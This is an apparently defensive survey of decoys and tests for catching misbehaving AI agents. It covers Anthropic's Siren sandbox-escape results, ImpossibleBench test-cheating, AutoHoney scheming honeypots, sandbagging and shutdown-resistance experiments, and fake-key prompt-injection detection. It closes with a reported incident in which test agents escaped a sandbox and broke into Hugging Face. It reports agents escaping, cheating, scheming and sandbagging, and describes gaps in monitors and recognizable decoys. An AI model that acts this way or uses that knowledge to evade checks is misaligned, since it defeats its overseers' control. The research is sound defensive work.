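The Tularosa study tested warnings on people with much more experience. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, in *The Tularosa Study*, recruited more than 130 professional penetration testers, whom organizations hire to break into their systems. Each spent a full day attacking a test network. The researchers varied both whether the network contained decoy systems and whether they told the testers that it might:

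| | Told that deception might be present | Told nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoys on the network | True warning | Decoys alone |
| No decoys | False warning | No deception |

The false warning separates the effect of suspicion from the effect of the decoys, because a tester who wastes time looking for decoys that don't exist can only be reacting to the warning.

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) reports in its summary of the results that decoys slowed the testers down, confused them and led them to set off alerts. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) found that decoys combined with a warning changed the testers' behavior most, compared with a network without deception. So the warning did not let these professionals simply avoid the decoys.

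This evidence is stronger than that from the student experiments, because the participants were professionals and the study had a proper control group. However, they were all attackers, so the study can't show how often decoys would disturb legitimate users. They also faced no punishment if the defenders noticed them, which may have made them bolder than criminals would be.

*Lessons Learned from SunDEW* (2020), a study of traps built into applications, found that attackers who knew about the traps were less likely to fall for them, but also held back from actions they might otherwise have taken. The study concludes that telling attackers about the traps may still benefit defenders.

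An operator who warned its own agents would face the same trade-off between preventing misbehavior and learning about it.

It isn't clear why warnings affected the professional testers but not the bankers. One possible reason is that the testers could choose among many machines and change their approach. The bankers had one list of requests and few ways to check which were fake, so their only real alternative was to stop cheating.

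### Pretending to be a trap

If suspecting a trap is enough to change an attacker's behavior, a defender may not need a real one. In *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, Rowe, Custy and Duong proposed making ordinary computers look like honeypots. Attackers avoid honeypots because a honeypot exposes their methods and is a poor base for further attacks.

A simple calculation, separate from their mathematical model, shows how this could work. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from breaking into a real computer and loses 40 by revealing a secret method to a honeypot. Attacking stops being worthwhile once the attacker thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the computer is a honeypot, so the disguise only has to raise that much doubt.

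Rowe and colleagues distorted text to see when people would notice deception, and found that people responded to subtle clues. They also ran a real honeypot and saw attacks on it fall over time. They took this as a possible sign that attackers were being scared away, but the attackers might also have lost interest or found easier targets.

Suspicion can slow attackers even when they continue. Bridges and colleagues note that attackers have a reason to check a system before they use a valuable technique on it, because it might be a honeypot. Many researchers also believe that attackers try easy, well-known methods first. Both habits give the defender more time.

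The threat of an alarm deters attackers only if they have something to lose. Criminals don't want to go to prison or reveal a method they could use again. An agent that is only trying to make a test pass may not care about being detected, and if so, the threat wouldn't deter it. An agent with a longer-term goal might care a great deal. Researchers have directly tested how suspicion affects agents, and those experiments are better evidence than an analogy with criminals.

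### Where agents differ from people

People search slowly and selectively. In Ben Salem's experiment, about 88% of decoy openings came from impostors browsing folders by hand and 12% from a search tool, which is why a folder on the desktop was such a good location. An agent can search every file in a project with one command, so a conspicuous location adds little. This is another reason to put decoys outside the agent's assigned directories.

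The detection times are also less reassuring for agents, which work faster than people. Ten minutes is fast for catching a person reading through documents, but an agent could copy a whole folder in the first few seconds, before anyone had read an alert.

The statistics don't transfer directly either. Ben Salem's 40 impostors were different people with different ideas about where to look, so catching them all is evidence about impostors in general. Forty sessions with the same model may be little more than one attacker repeating the same plan. If that model habitually bypasses the decoys, so will every copy that a company runs.

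An agent's training data may also include this research, such as the decoy file names that Bowen and colleagues published and Ben Salem's ranked list of decoy locations. The agent could use these details to recognize decoys. Bridges and colleagues describe a team that wrote 20 signatures for the default responses of freely available honeypots and used them to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. Custom names and locations would make decoys harder to recognize.

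The fake loan requests are less prone to false alarms from wide reading, because the alarm depended on what a banker did with a request after reading it. An operator could adapt the method by adding a few invented tickets to a support agent's queue, each with an easy but forbidden way to close it. An honest agent could read every ticket without setting off an alarm. But a model that recognized the invented tickets could handle those properly and cut corners on the rest.

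## Experiments that tempt AI agents in test environments

Researchers can tempt AI agents in ways that would be impractical with people. They can put one model through thousands of staged sessions, change a sentence in its instructions and run every session again. They can also build a test that an honest agent almost never triggers, so if an agent does trigger it, there is little doubt about what the agent did. Finding out why takes more work, because confusion, eagerness to finish the job and a goal of the agent's own can all produce the same violation.

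### A useful file outside the sandbox

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether its models leave a sandbox when they can. Siren gives an agent a routine task inside a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something useful for the task outside it. For example, an agent that can't connect to its test database might be able to find a working password in a folder that the sandbox should have hidden.

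*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes 26 weakened sandboxes that use several common kinds of isolation, including virtual machines. The bait is a credential, a file or a service that imitates the internet. Some versions add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. The combinations produce more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same test. The instructions never give the agent permission to leave the sandbox. *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting a Wired report, adds that each weakened sandbox sits inside a second one with no connection to the outside world, so an agent that gets out of the first can't do real damage.

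Anthropic ran six Claude models through Siren without the safeguards that come with its released products. In *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) lists three things Anthropic counted: attempts by an agent to reach something outside the sandbox, uses of what it found there, and uses that no reasonable reading of the task allows, which Anthropic calls misaligned use.

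The four most recent models (Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5) reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%. Misaligned use was much more common in two earlier models, occurring in 12.7% of scenarios for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

Recent models reached outside in at least a fifth of scenarios, but the report that Slashdot quotes gives 0.6% to 1.6% as the rate at which they "fell for the honeypot". A reader could wrongly conclude from the lower rate that the models left the bait alone at least 98% of the time.

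This difference affects what an operator can infer from a tripwire on the sandbox boundary. With the recent models, the tripwire would fire in up to a third of Siren's scenarios, and only 2% to 8% of those alarms would involve misaligned use. The rest would still be worth investigating because each one reveals a hole in the sandbox, but they would provide little evidence about the agent's motives. With Mythos 5, at least a quarter of the alarms would involve misaligned use, even if the model reached outside the sandbox in every scenario.

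Anthropic ran a separate test with more than 1,800 escape scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and just over 3% for both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. The improvement therefore extends beyond Siren's scenarios.

Anthropic hasn't fully established why the models improved, 杨 reports. O'Rahilly told Wired that the company had added training against this kind of rule-breaking, which "could be a driving factor". If the training scenarios resembled Siren's, the models may have learned to behave well around sandboxes without becoming more careful elsewhere. The second test only partly checks for this, because it also concerns sandbox escapes.

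The number of scenarios also makes the evidence look more varied than it is. Each sandbox appears in about 65 scenarios on average, and a rate of 0.6% is about ten scenarios in all. Those ten could all come from one sandbox with an unusual weakness.

Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before it deploys them, and Anthropic has also replayed Siren sessions to test its honeytokens.

### What changed the agents' behavior

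Anthropic varied the scenarios to learn what made agents reach outside and what stopped them. Faisal reports these effects:

| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
| --- | --- |
| Remove deadlines and warnings about cost | Changed by at most 6 percentage points |
| Remove text that gave the agent wide powers on its machine, or that asked for a thorough search and an account of what it had covered | Fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models |
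| Add a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Fell by 7 to 33 points |
| Name the type of sandbox and state six rules about its boundary | Fell by 68% to 96% of the original rate |
| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode, Anthropic's classifier for checking actions | Fell to between 0% and 3.7% of scenarios |

One of the six rules told the agent to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". With these rules, the recent models reached outside their limits in at most about 2% of scenarios. This suggests that in most of the original cases the agent either hadn't worked out where its limits were or thought a thorough search included everything it could reach. A few sentences would probably not stop an agent that had its own strong reason to get out, unless it took them as a sign that somebody was watching.

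The reporting tool gives an honest agent something useful to do when it finds a hole in the sandbox. Without the tool, the agent can only use the hole, ignore it or give up on the task. The log records the report as a separate action that nobody could mistake for an escape, and the operator learns where the hole is. If an agent has both the rules and the tool and still takes the password, few innocent explanations remain.

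With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero in five of the models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. If the scenarios are independent, zero cases in 1,700 could still mean a true rate of almost 0.2%, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic cautions that Siren's rates don't measure how often agents escape in real use, and that instructions are no substitute for configuring a sandbox properly. Even so, writing down the rules takes almost no effort and should give operators fewer violations and fewer ambiguous alarms.

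### Tests that no honest agent can pass

A passing test normally looks the same whether the agent fixed the program or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) removes this ambiguity by giving agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification (the description of what the program should do).

Suppose the specification sets a refund at 20.00, and the researchers alter the test to require 21.00. An agent that follows the specification will fail the test. If the test passes, the agent must have edited it, added a special case to the program or departed from the specification in some other way. Researchers can detect this from the test result alone, without reading the session.

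*ImpossibleBench* found that leading models frequently cheated on these tasks and that stronger models generally cheated more. In Siren, by contrast, the newest Claude models behaved best. O'Rahilly suggests that one reason may be that models think about whether to take the bait before they act, which could favor smarter models.

Both findings could be right. A more capable model is better at finding a way to cheat, and it may also be better at recognizing that it shouldn't. The developer's training could determine which effect is larger. Siren can't separate the two explanations, because the newer Claude models differ from the older ones in both ability and training. *ImpossibleBench* dates from 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 would cheat on the same tasks.

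A pass proves the agent departed from the specification, but it doesn't prove the agent meant to deceive. Programmers sometimes treat a test as the more precise statement of what they want. If the only instruction is to make the tests pass, an agent that returns 21.00 has arguably done as it was told. If the instructions say that the specification takes priority and that the agent should report any conflict, an honest misreading is much less plausible.

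The cheating rate on impossible tasks is also not a measure of the rate on ordinary ones, where an agent can usually succeed honestly and has less reason to look for a shortcut. But impossible tasks come up in real work, because tests contain mistakes. They also show what an agent does after an honest attempt has failed and it can pass only by cheating, which is when an operator most needs to know how it will behave.

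An operator could also use impossible tasks to check its own environment. If the agent can't edit the tests in a repository, it can pass an impossible task only by changing the program itself, probably by adding a special case for the tests. The operator could run the same tasks with and without that restriction and count how many passes remain when it applies. It could also add a few impossible tasks to a coding agent's normal queue, or invented tickets to a support agent's.

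### Opportunities to sabotage

In both Siren and *ImpossibleBench*, the bait is a shortcut to finishing the assigned task. An agent that takes the shortcut has overreached, but that doesn't show it has any goal besides finishing the task. To look for other goals, researchers have to give the agent a chance to do something the task doesn't require.

Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* describes two ways to test whether coding agents will undermine the safeguards used to oversee them. The first runs automated audits in simulated environments. The second uses honeypots modeled on the real code the company uses for alignment research. An agent working on such code could plausibly weaken a real safeguard, so the opportunity is less artificial than one in an invented company.

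*AutoHoney* automates building these honeypots. Its software generates opportunities to misbehave, places them in the codebases of software in actual use, and evaluates what the agent does. For example, an agent asked to reorganize some code might also have the chance to sabotage an oversight mechanism. *AutoHoney* calls such sabotage scheming, which means covertly acting on a misaligned goal.

To study scheming in current models, the researchers gave agents goals that conflicted with their assigned work. They put these goals in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task), in planted documentation or in cues in the code. They also varied how strongly the text pushed the agents. They call the resulting agents prompted model organisms, by analogy with the animals biologists breed to study disease.

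Across four codebases and several leading models, three conditions strongly predicted scheming: whether the agent had a goal at all, how intense the threat was, and the scope of the task. Urgency had a limited effect, and deadlines and cost warnings made little difference in Siren, so testers seem to gain little by staging an emergency. The wording of the assignment seems to matter much more, at least in Siren, where giving the agent broad authority or asking for a thorough search had large effects.

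Having a goal mattered more than what the goal was. Agents schemed substantially whether the goal was environmental advocacy, funding for libraries or the promotion of mechanical pencils. Leading models are unlikely to have a hidden preference for mechanical pencils, so they probably adopt a goal from their instructions or surroundings and then pursue it further than a developer would want.

The danger is real, because a careless colleague or an attacker could use a project's documentation to give an agent a goal that could lead it to scheme. However, an agent that picks up a goal from planted text is closer to one compromised by prompt injection than to one that chose to misbehave. *AutoHoney* can therefore show which conditions make scheming more likely once a goal is present, but not how often agents would scheme without one. The measured rates may also depend on whether the agents recognized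 the test, which usually reduced scheming, with notable exceptions.

### From a violation to a motive

Gerson and Aditya studied how to work out why a model did something wrong. They built more than 20 environments for this and found that most of the difficulty lay in the environments themselves, which often contained a simple explanation that the designers had overlooked. They recommend five principles:

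- The behavior should have several plausible causes, or no obvious one.
- The behavior should be surprising, given what researchers know about how models usually act.
- The instructions should have one clear meaning.
- Nothing in the environment should push the model toward the behavior.
- The situation should be realistic, and the model should not suspect a test.

The first two principles help researchers who want to practice on difficult cases. Someone testing an agent before deployment wants almost the opposite of the first principle, a violation with as few candidate causes as possible. Gerson and Aditya expect the other three principles to be the most useful for alignment tests in general.

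Their example of unclear instructions is a well-known Palisade Research experiment in which leading models resisted being shut down, in what looked like self-preservation. The models had been told to complete a task, but not whether the task or the shutdown took priority. According to Gerson and Aditya, the resistance vanished once the instructions put the shutdown first, even when the model was told that its operators would wipe and replace it.

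A push toward bad behavior can be harder to spot when it comes from the environment. In one of the researchers' own tests, a model had to describe every file in a folder. One file contained a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of the model, which warned that reporting certain files would lead to "corrective training" and told the model to leave them out. Because the note supplied both the bad action and a reason for it, the researchers couldn't tell whether a model that complied wanted to avoid retraining or was simply following the note.

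Another test was not realistic enough. The model had to guess a secret number, and the game's code revealed the location of the file containing the answer. Some models frequently read the file. But a competent tester would be unlikely to leave the answer there by accident, so a model could reasonably think that reading the file was part of the puzzle, as in hacking contests where players are supposed to find a way in.

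Judged by the same principles, the larger experiments have weaknesses. In Siren's original scenarios, the agent had no permission to leave the sandbox, but instructions to search thoroughly pushed it to look further. Anthropic's measure of misaligned use partly addresses this problem by excluding anything that a reasonable reading of the task would allow. *AutoHoney* deliberately pushes its agents, which is acceptable for comparing conditions but makes any conclusion about the agents' own motives very weak.

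### The case of the failed arithmetic test

Gerson and Aditya show how much wording can matter in a test for sandbagging (performing badly on purpose), which they based on earlier work by Apollo Research. A model learns that it is taking an evaluation for deployment, then reads in a documentation file that a model scoring above 50% on arithmetic will not be deployed and will undergo "unlearning", a procedure for removing abilities. The model can score close to 100%, so a score of 50% or less suggests that it failed deliberately.

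DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%. An obvious interpretation is that the models wanted to be deployed and keep their abilities.

R1's written reasoning suggested instead that it scored low because it thought the user wanted a low score. It often reached this conclusion by quoting a sentence from its instructions, "We want to determine whether you can be deployed", and combining it with the rule that high scorers would not be deployed. The researchers removed the sentence, made the documentation longer and moved the passage about consequences into a list of past changes at the bottom of the file. They added a note there that the passage had been removed so that models wouldn't see it during evaluation, but that the policy still applied. R1's sandbagging rate fell to 4.2%, close to the rate at which it scored that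 badly when it had no reason to do badly. The rate for o3 fell to zero.

Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the sandbagging. Their experiment strongly suggests that the original result was not good evidence of self-preservation. It is weaker evidence that confusion was the whole explanation, because they changed several things at once. Moving the consequences to the bottom of a longer file made them less prominent, so they may have had less influence on the models. In another version, which left the consequences in place but marked the section for models to ignore, R1's sandbagging rate was 6.5%. That version had a similar problem, because it told the model to disregard the consequences that might have tempted it. A cleaner test would leave the file unchanged and add one sentence asking the model to score as high as it can.

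The method is still useful because researchers who see a violation can guess its cause, change the environment to remove that cause, and run the test again. If the behavior disappears and nothing else changed, the guess was probably right. If it persists, they have ruled out one innocent explanation.

Clear instructions can make taking the bait much stronger evidence that an agent has a goal of its own. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents have such a goal and take the bait 80% of the time because of it. The other 900 have no goal except finishing the task, but with vague instructions 30% of them take the bait too. That makes 80 violations from the first group and 270 from the second, so an agent that takes the bait has a 23% chance of having its own goal. If clear rules reduce the second group's rate to 2% and the first group's rate stays the same, the second group produces only 18 violations,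 and the chance rises to 82%.

Clear rules could also make the first group more cautious. If its violation rate fell from 80% to 20%, the chance that an agent that broke a rule belonged to this group would be 53%. A violation would still be much stronger evidence than before, but the test would miss 80 of the 100 agents it was meant to find.

Even with clear instructions, researchers can't tell whether an agent is overreaching or pursuing a goal of its own, because it may understand a rule and break it just to finish the job. In Siren, the password or file outside the sandbox always helps with the task. To help distinguish the two motives, researchers could run the same scenarios with bait that is useless for the task but would give the agent more access or weaken its oversight. An agent that takes only the bait that helps with the task is probably overreaching. If an agent regularly goes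 after the other kind, despite clear rules and with no hint that it should, its operators have much more reason to suspect a separate goal.

Gerson and Aditya report that current models are generally not misaligned enough to misbehave consistently unless the scenario is somewhat contrived. They name cheating and deception in realistic coding work as exceptions, and plan to study these next. They also warn that developers will tend to react too weakly when the motive behind a violation is unclear. Operators therefore have reason to contain an agent after a serious violation, even before anyone knows the motive.

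## Experiments on how often planted decoys catch AI agents

Anthropic also used Siren to estimate how often its honeytokens would stop an agent that leaves its sandbox. Pogorelec reports that 1,294 of 1,753 recorded sessions included an escape, and that a honeytoken would have blocked a request to the model in 1,209 of those, or 93%. Nobody had told these agents to break out, so they resemble an operator's own agents more than the agents in most decoy trials do. Companies that sell decoys have measured similar or higher rates, but for agents told to attack.

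### Replaying the escapes

During the original sessions, a tripwire outside each weakened sandbox recorded any escape. The researchers later replayed the sessions and checked whether a honeytoken appeared in the text the model received.

A replay can answer that question reliably because the hook only looks for an exact match, which works the same way on a recording, but it can't show what the agent would have done after the block. A live agent whose subagent had failed might have tried another way out. The command that read the string had also already run by then, so a block might have come too late to prevent harm. In 11 of the 1,209 sessions, the model had already seen the secret before the block, but excluding them barely changes the rate.

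In the other 85 escapes, the tripwire went off but no honeytoken reached the model in a form that the hook could match. The agent may have gone somewhere that held no honeytoken or used a file without displaying it, or the harness may have cut off the output before the honeytoken. The misses may also be concentrated in a few sandboxes. The 26 sandboxes averaged about 50 escapes each, so two of them could account for most of the 85. Honeytokens would then work almost perfectly in most sandboxes and hardly at all in those two, and an operator with only one sandbox couldn't rely on the average detection rate.

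Anthropic's researchers had built the weaknesses themselves, so they knew where an escaping agent would come out. An operator who knew that would fix the weakness. For an unknown weakness, the operator has to guess where to put the strings, so coverage would probably be lower.

The agents in the replay also escaped more often than the recent Claude models that O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested, in 74% of sessions compared with a fifth to a third. An older model or more tempting conditions could explain the difference. If the replayed agents were less cautious, they may also have looked around more after escaping and so found more of the strings. An agent that takes one password and goes back to its task would be harder to catch.

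The 93% figure covers only escapes, so it can't be used to estimate false alarms. There should be few, because an agent that stays inside the sandbox can't read strings outside it. But someone might later share a folder with the agent and forget that it holds a honeytoken. The 459 sessions without a recorded escape are too few to confirm that false alarms are rare. Even if none of them contained a honeytoken, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.65%, at the 95% confidence level. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions with 10 misaligned ones, that rate would produce about 650 false alarms and nine real ones.

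### Agents with orders to attack

Tracebit tests its decoys, which it calls canaries, on agents that attack simulated companies in AWS. Each simulated company has about 300 resources, including accounts, backups and working code, and several routes from an account with limited access to sensitive data. Tracebit reports that, without decoys, an agent takes 15 to 20 minutes to fully compromise the most complex version.

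Tracebit's first benchmark covered 951 runs by ten leading models. According to its *AI agents vs canaries*, the agents gained administrator access in 14 minutes on average, and canaries warned the defender first in 95.9% of cases. Those cases are only the runs that compromised the account, not all 951, according to API Evangelist's *Webinar* (2026), which reposts Tracebit's summary. So in about one successful attack in 25, the defender got no warning in time. In a later trial, Tracebit found that no agent completed a route without setting off a canary at some point, though not necessarily before the damage.

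In November 2026, Tracebit ran the same kind of trial with ARTEX, a tool in which several AI agents cooperate to attack a target chosen by a person. Google's incident responders have seen real attackers use it. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs with six models, and every run touched a canary. If the runs were independent, the true rate would probably be at least 95%. But ten runs with the same model may follow much the same plan, so the evidence is closer to six independent trials than to 59.

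ARTEX agents are also unusually easy to catch because they search so widely. Google recorded one that listed more than 110,000 entries from a single company directory server. An agent that only needs a password for its test database might look in three or four places, so it could be far less likely to encounter a decoy, even in the same account.

Tracebit has a commercial interest in high catch rates, and it built both the attack routes and the decoys along them. Its engineers report that in earlier versions of the simulation, agents recognized that the AWS account was fake, found access that a previous agent had left behind, or completed attacks that the scoring software failed to count. Leftover access could lower the measured catch rate by letting an agent skip part of a route and the decoys on it. Tracebit now starts every run from a blank copy.

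The ARTEX trial also included nine traps meant to waste an attacker's time or mislead it. One was a fake security report that listed resources with real weaknesses and described them as honeypots. Agents reached at least one of their objectives in 11 of the 59 runs with both canaries and traps, compared with 58 of 60 runs with neither. Canaries alone might have caught fewer agents, because the traps could keep an agent in the account longer and give it more time to touch a canary.

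A questionnaire study by the security company Horizon3.ai found a lower rate. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) gave 21 models 174 written samples of what an attacker might find, such as file listings and web traffic, and recorded what each model chose to attack. The models chose to attack the decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers in an earlier study. Rates for individual models ranged from 61% to 92%. When a model had identified a decoy as a trap in its reasoning, it still chose to attack it 73% of the time.

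The models also picked out 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for the humans. They may therefore have marked more items overall, which carries no penalty in a questionnaire. In a live attack, touching a decoy can end the operation, so a model might be more selective.

### Decoys made for language models

Most of these decoys would also fool a person. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) instead designed defenses around the weaknesses of language models, such as their biases and limited memory. Their 15 techniques include honeytokens that reveal an intruder to be an AI, misdirection that hides valuable files, and traps that keep an agent stuck in a loop. They tested the defenses on 11 machines built for hacking contests and protected all of them.

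Eleven successes out of 11 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%. Protection also differs from detection, because an agent stuck in a loop has failed even if nobody knows it was there.

A honeytoken that works on language models in general can distinguish an AI intruder from a human one, but it can't distinguish an operator's misbehaving agent from an honest one running on the same model. To do that, the decoy has to depend on something that differs between the two agents, such as whether the agent has left its assigned folder.

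### Fake keys in the agent's context

A decoy can also be placed in the context window, the text that a model can see at one time. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) studies agents whose context contains credentials alongside web pages or emails from outsiders. These pages or emails may hide instructions telling the agent to reveal the credentials, an attack called prompt injection. Defenses against prompt injection could also catch an agent that chose to leak a credential.

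In their design, the real credentials stay in a separate store that only the tool software reads. The model sees fake ones, which a program generates by imitating the character patterns of real keys. A detector then searches each reply for the fakes. If some real keys are visible too, and an attacker picks one visible key at random, the chance of detection is:

```
k / (m + k) × (1 − miss rate)
```

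Here k is the number of fake keys and m is the number of real ones. With four fakes, one real key and a 1% miss rate, the chance of catching the attacker is 79%. That chance could fall to almost nothing if the attacker can tell which key is real.

In a small test, the detector recognized 99% of leaked fakes. But on a broader set of attacks from public benchmarks, it caught only 30%, probably because many of the attacks never produced a fake key in a form that it could match. Combining it with other monitors raised the catch rate and also the false alarm rate:

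| Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms on benign prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake keys alone | 30% | 0.00 |
| Fake keys and a filter on incoming text | 82% | 15% |
| Fake keys and a running estimate of leakage | 71% | 0.8% |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 88% | 1.5% |
| Fake keys, leakage estimate and probe | 94% | 1.8% |

The leakage estimate adds up how much each reply seems to reveal about the secrets. Chauhan and Revankar built it for leaks that happen a little at a time, and tested it on 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each. It caught 90% of them, while fake keys alone caught 6%. It sometimes missed leaks in short conversations because the total never reached the threshold.

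The detector searches an agent's written replies but not the arguments of its tool calls, where coding agents mostly use credentials. If the agent in the running example put a fake administrator key into a login command, the detector would miss it. Chauhan and Revankar call this gap severe and recommend applying the same checks to tool calls before they run.

### Minutes of warning

In the runs of Tracebit's benchmark that produced a warning, the median time between the first canary alert and the attacker's first critical action was eight minutes. Defenders may have less time with a decoy AWS key that relies on Amazon's activity log, for which Zeltser estimates a delay of 2 to 30 minutes. If the benchmark measures from when the agent touches the decoy rather than when the alert arrives, that delay could use up all eight minutes.

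The ARTEX trial measured time to the first recorded touch:

| Model | Median time to first touch | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
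| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | None reached |

For five of the six models, the median was under five minutes. The last column includes only successful runs, and the traps had slowed the agents down, so the gap before the first objective is less reassuring than it looks. The figure for GPT-5.6 Cyber in that column comes from a single run.

Astra took about three times as long as the next slowest model to touch a canary. It may have searched more carefully, or one of the traps may have kept it busy before it reached a canary. An operator would want to know which, because careful searching could also lower the catch rate in an account with fewer decoys.

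An attacker needs several steps to get from a limited account to an administrator's, so an early alert leaves time to respond. An agent that overreaches may need only one, such as logging in with a key it has just found. A tripwire that blocks the agent's next request could then help more than an alert that arrives within minutes, but only a check that runs before the command could stop the login itself.

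### Honest agents among decoys

The trials differ most in what the agents were told to do and in whether any honest work was included:

| Trial | Agents | Instructions | Decoys | Result | False alarms measured? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, replay | Agents in weakened sandboxes | Routine tasks | Strings outside the sandbox | Would have blocked 93% of 1,294 escapes | Not by this figure, which covers only escapes |
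| Tracebit, benchmark | Ten leading models | Attack a cloud account | Canaries | Warning first in 95.9% of successful attacks | No, every run was an attack |
| Tracebit, ARTEX | Teams of agents on six models | Attack a cloud account | Canaries and nine traps | All 59 runs touched a canary | No, every run was an attack |
| Prinos and colleagues | 21 models | Choose targets in a questionnaire | Fake files, keys and web traffic | Took the bait 78.5% of the time | No, every model played an attacker |
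| Ayzenshteyn and colleagues | Automated hacking agents | Attack contest machines | Traps and honeytokens for language models | Protected all 11 machines | No, the machines had no ordinary users |
| Chauhan and Revankar | Open-weight and closed models | Answer prompts, some with hidden attacks | Fake keys in the context | Caught 30% of attacks | Yes, 0.00 on 1,000 benign prompts |

The 1,000 benign prompts included legitimate requests to use tools, so they are the most direct evidence here on false alarms. But even zero false alarms in 1,000 prompts would be consistent with a true rate of 3 in 1,000. A coding session may involve hundreds of requests to the model, and at that rate per request, even 100 requests would have a 26% chance of causing at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. False alarms would probably cluster, which would lower that chance, but it could still be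 far too high for an alarm that ends the session.

Operators most need a trial that counts how often capable agents trigger decoys during ordinary work. The agents would fix bugs, update documentation and investigate failed logins, with decoys both inside and outside the project folder. The decoys would report access without blocking it. Researchers would record separately whether an agent listed, read or used a decoy, because these events probably have very different false alarm rates. Some tasks would need to involve searching a whole project or finding a missing credential, since honest agents are most likely to touch decoys during that kind of work.

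A person would then have to review each alarm. An agent that uses a decoy key during ordinary work may really be overreaching, and counting that as a false alarm would make the decoy look worse than it is. To measure how often the decoys catch misbehavior, the researchers could stage opportunities to misbehave in the same environment, with the same models and decoys. The false-alarm rate and the catch rate would then come from comparable sessions. An operator could put both into Bayes' rule instead of combining a catch rate for attackers with a guess at how often honest agents trigger decoys.

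With no false alarms in 3,000 honest sessions, the researchers could rule out a false-alarm rate above 1 in 1,000. Large developers could test for much lower rates, since OpenAI's internal monitoring covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months.

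## Deployed systems and incidents: what was noticed, when and how

Decoys have caught real intruders, but no decoy revealed any of the AI agent incidents described below. People discovered those incidents from unusual network activity, a search of old transcripts, or records that an unrelated website happened to keep. Discovery took a few days in some cases and several months in others.

### A decoy key at Grafana Labs

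The clearest success in a deployed system involved a human attacker. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how the monitoring software company had planted fake AWS keys among the secrets that GitHub stores for its automated builds. Some keys were available to every repository in the organization, so a break-in at any of them could trigger an alert. Others were each limited to a single repository, to show where an intruder had got in.

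On April 26, 2025, an outsider exploited a flaw in one of Grafana's automated processes and copied a set of secrets. The attacker then ran a program that checked with Amazon whether the stolen keys worked. One key was a decoy, and Thinkst, which was monitoring the decoy's account, sent an alert to Grafana's Slack. The alert led the security team to the exact point of entry, and the team contained the intrusion within minutes. By May 12 it had finished investigating and found no changes to Grafana's code and no access to production systems or customer data.

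The attacker also deleted traces from GitHub, but this couldn't undo the alert, because Amazon and Thinkst held the evidence. Grafana had paid for decoy keys that the checking program couldn't detect as fake. The program can detect Thinkst's free decoys, so those would probably have raised no alarm.

Grafana says it has planted tens of thousands of decoys. Before it told staff about them, a few employees triggered some while looking around, and the security team resolved each case by asking the employee why. Grafana notes that keeping decoys secret causes more false alarms but works better against insiders, whom a misbehaving agent resembles.

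Grafana's alarm went off only after the attacker had the secrets. A tripwire on any build that outsiders could start and that had access to secrets might have fired before the theft. This is also a single case, and Grafana sells the software that handled its alerts. A company whose decoys missed an intruder would probably have nothing to publish.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, in a sandbox that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board.

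According to OpenAI's technical report, the first signs appeared two months earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write to the server, so they didn't have to break in.

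| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags a scan of the internal network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of the package server, and take it offline |
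| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

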